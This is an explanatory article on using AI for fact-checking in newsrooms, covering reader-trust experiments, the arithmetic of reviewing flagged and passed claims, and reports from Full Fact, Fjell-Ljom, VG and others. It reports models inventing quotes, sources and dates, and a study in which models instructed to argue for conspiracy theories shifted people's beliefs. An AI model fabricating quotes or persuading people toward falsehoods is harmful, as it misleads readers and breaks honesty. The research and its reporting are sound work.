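Most of the problems involved true headlines. ChatGPT, which had no access to current news, confirmed only 3 of the 20, called 4 false and gave uncertain answers on 13. Readers' belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 points. Their belief in false headlines on which it gave uncertain answers rose by 9.12 points, though that figure is based on only two headlines. Readers may have taken an uncertain answer as mild support.

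Search has since fixed much of this. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss them with a chatbot and then rate them again. The two chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search. The researchers gave one a left-leaning outlook and left-leaning news sources, and the other the right-leaning equivalents. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. They were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the kind of headline.

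This table shows the average change in trust in the two experiments, one in which people used both bots and one in which they chose:

| Headline | After a correct verdict | After a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Many readers didn't notice the mistake, even though they could see the sources and ask unlimited questions. They were somewhat less likely to be misled when a bot called a false headline true. The bots helped readers overall because most verdicts were right. But the study had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from people trying to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

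Bots from the other side of politics changed people's minds nearly as much as bots from their own side. People usually recognised which way a bot leaned, and when they had a choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one on their own side. However, a bot that seemed politically distant was less convincing about true headlines that were awkward for the reader's own party.

Other studies differ on whether readers trust AI or human fact-checkers more. CU Boulder (2026) describes two large experiments from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, 291 participants trusted the two about equally. They expected AI to be objective and good at spotting suspicious wording, and people to be better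 at weighing evidence from several sources, but neither expectation helps a reader tell whether a particular verdict is wrong.

An operator can also instruct a model to mislead readers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and people who had heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. A later correction undid the harm, but outside an experiment someone first has to notice that a correction is needed.

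### Which of 300 claims should a person read?

There would be little point in using the machine if a publisher had a person check everything. Suppose a report contains 300 claims, of which 30 are false, and the machine catches 90% of the false claims and passes 90% of the true ones. It flags 27 false claims and 27 true ones, and passes 243 true claims and 3 false ones. Half of its 54 flags are wrong, while almost 99% of the 246 claims it passes are true.

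Suppose also that the reviewer recognises every false claim they read. These are the main choices, with averages where chance is involved:

| What the person reads | Claims read | False claims found | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Flags and 50 random passed claims | 104 | 27.6 | 2.4 |
| Flags and every passed claim among the 30 riskiest | about 79 | 27.3 | 2.7 |
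| Everything | 300 | 30 | 0 |

Reviewing only the flagged claims is efficient, since half of them are false. But even a careful reviewer never sees the three false claims that the machine failed to flag. They may not suspect that it missed any, because the only mistakes they see it make are false alarms.

A random sample of 50 passed claims has about an even chance of including at least one of the three, since the chance of missing all of them is 196/246 × 195/245 × 194/244, or 50.4%. The reviewer would have to read 155 passed claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and all 246 to be sure of finding all three.

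Sampling is therefore a poor way to remove the errors from a single report. It's more useful for estimating how many errors the checker misses. A sample of 50 with no errors is weak evidence, because even if the checker had missed 12 false claims, the sample would contain none of them about 6% of the time. But if the publisher samples 50 passed claims from each of ten similar reports, it should find about six missed errors and can check whether they have something in common, such as old statistics or a dropped qualifier.

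The third choice is to select claims for review by the harm an error would do. A person would read every claim that accuses someone of a crime, gives the dose of a drug or quotes a living person, whether or not the checker passed it. If 30 of the 300 claims are of these kinds and the checker does as well on them as on the rest, it will pass about 25 of them. A reviewer who reads those 25 will find no more errors per claim than one who samples at random, but will find the errors that could lead to a court case. Without this review, roughly a quarter of such reports would still contain at least one of those errors.

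The weakness of choosing which claims to review by how dangerous an error would be is that somebody has to recognise the danger in advance. The date a minister sold shares looks like a minor detail, but an article that wrongly puts the sale the day before a market-moving announcement, instead of the day after, implies insider trading. A reviewer who sorts claims by how alarming they sound could easily leave the date unchecked.

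A publisher could also review the claims that the checker passed with the least confidence. If the confidence scores are informative, this should find more errors per claim reviewed than a random sample would. But it would miss confident mistakes, which made up more than half of the model's errors in Jain and colleagues' study.

Real reviewers also make mistakes on the claims they read. Suppose a reviewer judges the flags as accurately as Jain and colleagues' raters did when shown the evidence. Those raters were correct 79% of the time where the machine was right and 64% of the time where it was wrong. At those rates, the reviewer would confirm 21 of the 27 correct flags and dismiss 6, and would clear 17 of the 27 false alarms and wrongly uphold the other 10. Nine false claims would then reach print, six because the reviewer dismissed the flag and three because nobody reviewed them. The raters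 were crowd workers judging unusually hard sentences, so a trained fact-checker should do better. But a publisher with money to either improve the review of flags or check a larger sample should probably start with the flags.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Attention tends to fade in work like reading passed claims, where only one in 82 is false. At four minutes per claim, a reviewer would spend more than three hours on a sample of 50 and find, on average, less than one error. In most of the experiments above, between 30% and 50% of the answers or claims were wrong, so people had good reason to stay suspicious. They may catch fewer errors when nearly everything they read is true.

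A better checker makes this worse. If it caught 99% of false claims and passed 99% of true ones, it would flag about 32 claims in the same report, and more than 90% of those flags would be right. It would miss a false claim in about one report out of four. Reviewers would soon learn that they could agree with every verdict and almost never be wrong. That habit would usually be sensible, but it would let the rare mistake through.

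The vigilance decrement therefore returns, but in a milder form, because the reviewer reads 104 claims instead of 300 and can take breaks. A publisher can also shuffle the 54 flagged claims together with the 50 sampled ones and hide the machine's verdicts, so that the reviewer sees only each claim and its evidence, as in the most successful of Jain and colleagues' displays. About 27% of the claims in the pile will then be false, and the reviewer can't tell which ones the machine passed.

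None of these experiments tested that arrangement on working fact-checkers. Reviewers would take longer over the flags, because they wouldn't know what the machine had marked as wrong. They could look at that after recording their own verdict, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did.

Planting a few errors in the material under review would show how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors over a month, the publisher knows that a sample the reviewer calls clean may still contain errors. The publisher also has to remove the eight missed errors before publication.

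## What newsrooms and fact-checkers report from practice

Professional fact-checkers can describe things that most experiments leave out, such as which tasks they give to a model and which mistakes they repeatedly correct. They can rarely give an error rate, because that would require counting every answer, including the correct ones, and finding the mistakes nobody noticed at the time. Dungee (2026), in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, reports that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms evaluate their AI tools.

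Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, has been unusually open about its mistakes with AI. Since January 2026 it has tried AI on at least a hundred stories, to summarise documents, rework press releases, draft articles and suggest headlines. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that the models invented quotes, mixed up dates and sums, left out important context, and drew conclusions with more certainty than the sources justified. Several times, when asked to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the AI included quotes although the minutes contained none. The content of the quotes was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said them.

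The paper reduced the problem by having the model check the quotes in its own answer. It can't measure the improvement properly because it hasn't yet built tests it can rerun after each change. To protect its sources, it also runs its models on its own computer, and these models are not always as strong as the best commercial ones. Its list of errors is therefore more useful for showing editors what to look for than for estimating how often a leading model goes wrong.

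Professional fact-checkers describe similar errors. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from organisations working in 41 countries. The fact-checkers used AI to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and find already-checked claims. They had also encountered invented sources, bias, and fluent but misleading answers. A companion paper, *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), adds that they had trouble tracing where information came from and that the tools worked better in some languages than in others. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so the tools they describe are old by now.

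Fact-checkers use AI at every stage of their work, from spotting claims to sending corrections to people who saw the false version, according to *Fact-checking* (Fengler, 2026), a report on research presented at a German conference. But fact-checkers consider tools for detecting AI-generated material unreliable, and a result such as "60–70% AI-generated" is hard to explain to readers.

### Eighty-two pictures overnight

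Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online information and has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, is much more enthusiastic. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes leaving an agent to work overnight on 82 pictures that were circulating on X. Caulfield thought that not one person in a thousand could have matched the results. Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI that checks claims in batches, but concedes that the agent's work "requires human validation".

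One of the pictures shows two children in a shop with copies of the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. A post on X presented them as the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, so they met around 2009. It also noticed that the children were holding the PlayStation 2 edition, while green Xbox copies stood behind the boy. Rockstar, the game's publisher, had announced a North American Xbox release for June 7, 2005, after the supposed date of the picture. The agent concluded that the shopping trip was fabricated and that the distorted lettering on the cases suggested AI.

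A reviewer would first have to check in the picture that the green cases are Xbox copies of that game, since the lettering is distorted and the agent may have misread it. Opening the interview and Rockstar's announcement would take a few more minutes.

The reviewer would then have to consider what each clue proves. The release date shows only that the picture doesn't come from 2004, because a genuine photograph from 2006 could show the same shelf. The interview shows that Bieber and Gomez had not met as children, but the picture could still be a real photograph of two other children. Together, the clues are enough to reject the story in the post, but not to establish that AI made the picture.

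Better evidence for that was available. Caulfield says the picture carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and its partners add to images made with their AI tools, but the agent couldn't read it. Caulfield added this check by hand to a couple of other results, which took about thirty seconds. The check requires a tool rather than human judgement, and a later version of the agent may well have that tool.

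Another picture seemed to show the wrestler and actor John Cena in public in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. He holds the same paper in both pictures, and the truck's taillight and the pattern on the wall match. This kind of work suits an agent especially well, because a person might need hours to find the original among millions of pictures but can confirm the match in a minute.

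A third picture, of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, needed more judgement. It carried the watermark, but that doesn't show which part of an image AI made or changed. Kennedy did wear a brace. The post also claimed that the brace caused his death, and a published review of his medical records describes its role as disputed. If an editor labelled the post "fake", readers might think he never wore a brace.

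Validation takes longer when the stakes are higher. In another case, Caulfield used AI to check a respected fact-checking organisation's finding about the order of awards at the Nobel ceremony. The AI's evidence contradicted the organisation and supported Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Caulfield confirmed the order in the event's agenda, then found each award in a video of the ceremony and watched them in sequence. The physics prize came first, as Grokipedia had stated. AI helped find the right moments in the video, but anyone can check the answer by watching the recording.

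None of this gives the agent's error rate. Caulfield built the agent, chose which results to show, and doesn't report how many of the 82 needed correcting. Even if all 82 were right, that would be statistically consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%.

### A fact-checking organisation's list of errors

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, came to a much less favourable view of AI chatbots. In February 2026 it began asking them about claims it was investigating, just before it published its own articles and again afterwards. Reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini.

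In five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Several entries cover the same mistake by more than one model. Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 involved pictures or videos. For example, three models accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed a named street in Tel Aviv, and gave a date and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

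Fact-check articles from Full Fact often helped. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected themselves once Full Fact's article was online. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and said that the website version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. That retest is weak evidence, because Full Fact's articles were already online by then and Gemini could have found them. The complaint about outdated models is fairer, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, was wrong in seven of the 33 earlier cases. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to posts instead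 of the pictures or videos. With only a link, a model may not have had access to the picture it was describing.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from its list either. Thirty-three failures would be alarming out of 100 but a fairly good result out of 1,000.

Caulfield and Full Fact could both be right, because they tested different tools on different material. Caulfield's agent was tuned on a couple of hundred examples and could search overnight. Many of its results drew on older fact-checks. Full Fact asked general chatbots single questions before its own fact-check existed. New claims are hard for people too, as the disagreements among RealTiCheck's professionals showed. A publisher can reasonably try an agent like Caulfield's and still forbid reporters to settle a question by asking a chatbot.

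### Who pays for the human check

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests headlines, search terms and similar details for the 200 or so articles it publishes every day. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes how a second model reviews these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks each suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

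These people check only what the AI added to an article. The second model may reject sound suggestions and pass bad ones, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. Trattner has ties to the newsrooms, because VG's owner and the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre Trattner directs.

Bergens Tidende's development editor gave Trattner estimates of how long checking takes. The paper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each. A reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and an editor's review adds another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes.

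AI saves the reporter roughly one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom, if an editor would have read a version written by a person anyway. If the editor's review is an extra step, the two checks can take up to four minutes, which cancels some of the saving. These figures are all estimates, because nobody timed the work.

The check is quick because the reporter already knows the story. Trattner contrasts this with office workers, who often have to work out what a correct answer would look like before they can judge the AI's version. In one survey of 3,200 employees, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them. A fact-checker reviewing an unfamiliar claim is more like the office worker than the Norwegian reporter, so a publisher shouldn't rely on these estimates to plan on seconds per claim.

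Trattner also heard two very different accounts of how often AI invents things. The Bergens Tidende editor said AI summaries of finished articles almost never contained inventions, while a specialist at the paper's owner called inventions "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Neither remark is much use to another newsroom unless it is reported with the task it describes.

AI can save time for some people in a newsroom while giving others more to check. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 newsroom leaders and experts from 13 countries discussed how they supervise AI. Much of the extra work seems to fall on editors who were already overstretched. At Scroll, an Indian news site, staff found it tiring to examine AI-assisted text far more closely than a colleague's. Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted text they have to review.

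Even the German news magazine Der Spiegel, which has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, publishes too many articles for its staff to check them all. The Online News Association's *Case Study* describes a trial tool the magazine built to automate routine verification. A tool that misses many errors could still be useful on articles that no person would have checked, as long as editors don't treat those articles as fully checked.

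### The work people keep

Newsrooms already use AI for part of almost every job in fact-checking. This table sets out what they tend to keep for people:

| Work | How AI helps | Why people still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing witnesses | Transcribes and translates | Somebody has to find witnesses and win their trust |
| Getting unpublished records | Searches them afterwards | A search engine can't reach them |
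| Choosing what to check | Finds claims and ranks them by likely harm | Editors decide which harms matter most |
| Judging fairness and context | Summarises evidence and drafts text | It requires local knowledge and editorial values |
| Answering for a correction | Helps to find the error | Readers expect a person or publisher to take responsibility |

Models can't search for evidence that nobody has published. At a March 2026 conference summarised in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), the Nigerian journalist Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi said this was why AI could not take reporters' jobs. In rural areas, where reliable government data is often missing, a reporter can go and look. Niamh McIntyre, who investigates technology companies, finds sources among their lowest-paid workers, who may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues. A machine could phone these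 workers, but those who risk losing their jobs by talking may want to know and trust the person asking.

A Reuters investigation in Syria combined human reporting with AI tools. Reporters photographed tens of thousands of documents from the security forces of Bashar al-Assad, the country's former ruler. Reuters then built AI tools to translate, index and search them, and exposed a plan to move a mass grave. Reading so many pages by hand would have taken far longer, but the tools depended on reporters to collect the documents first.

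Choosing what to check is already partly automated. Full Fact and the Spanish organisation Maldita use language models to find claims in millions of sentences, and a newer version of the system ranks the claims by the harm they could do. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society*, an editorial, describes a similar proposal to check first the claims that can harm individuals, groups or society. A model can apply such a rule to far more text than any newsroom could read. People still have to write the rule, which includes deciding whether a false cancer cure matters more than a false story about an election.

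The fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed suggested dividing the work by difficulty and harm. Volunteers, helped by AI, would handle simple claims, such as old pictures presented as new, while professionals would investigate contested or dangerous ones. Part of this plan is already happening, since AI writers now produce about half of the notes visible on X. But simple claims can also be dangerous. Several of the old videos on Full Fact's list were presented as showing missile attacks during a war.

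One interviewee worried that AI developed in one part of the world for use everywhere misunderstands questions from other places. Full Fact's list contains likely examples. Grok misidentified a Gujarati community event in Blackburn as a council meeting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Better models and more training data may reduce such errors. For now, someone who knows the language and the place should check these claims.

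### What models can't do and what publishers won't hand over

Fact-checkers often give two reasons at once for keeping people in charge. One fact-checker told Bozkurt and colleagues that AI alone should not decide what is true because "it is not fully capable" of checking everything. That reason holds only until the tools improve. Watermark checks, mistaken dates and weak performance in some languages are limits of the same kind, and editors should test them again whenever a new model comes out.

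Other limits reflect choices about who should have authority, and would remain even if a model made no mistakes. Fjell-Ljom never lets AI make editorial decisions. *Tool, Not Replacement* (Jost, 2026) reports that Keystone-SDA, the Swiss news agency, likewise holds a person responsible for any error. The Guardian has decided against a public chatbot for now, partly because nobody would edit its replies or answer for them as editors do for an article. Bergens Tidende lets AI summarise the paper's own stories but not write them.

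Fengler observes that fact-checkers who insist on human control are also defending their jobs and standing. Caulfield built an agent and has an interest in its success. These interests are a reason to trust both sides' descriptions of particular cases more than their forecasts about the profession, though either side may still be right.

The law gives publishers another reason to keep a person responsible. Since August 2026, the European Union has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees the responsible use of AI at Czech Television, doubts how well the exception will work. She told the Reuters Institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and to end up with an almost finished article.

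Editors who are responsible for approving claims have a reason to check them, but they also need time. An editor with 300 claims to approve before a deadline can sign them all off without opening a single source. Scroll limits how much each person reviews, which addresses this problem more directly than requiring a human to make the final decision.
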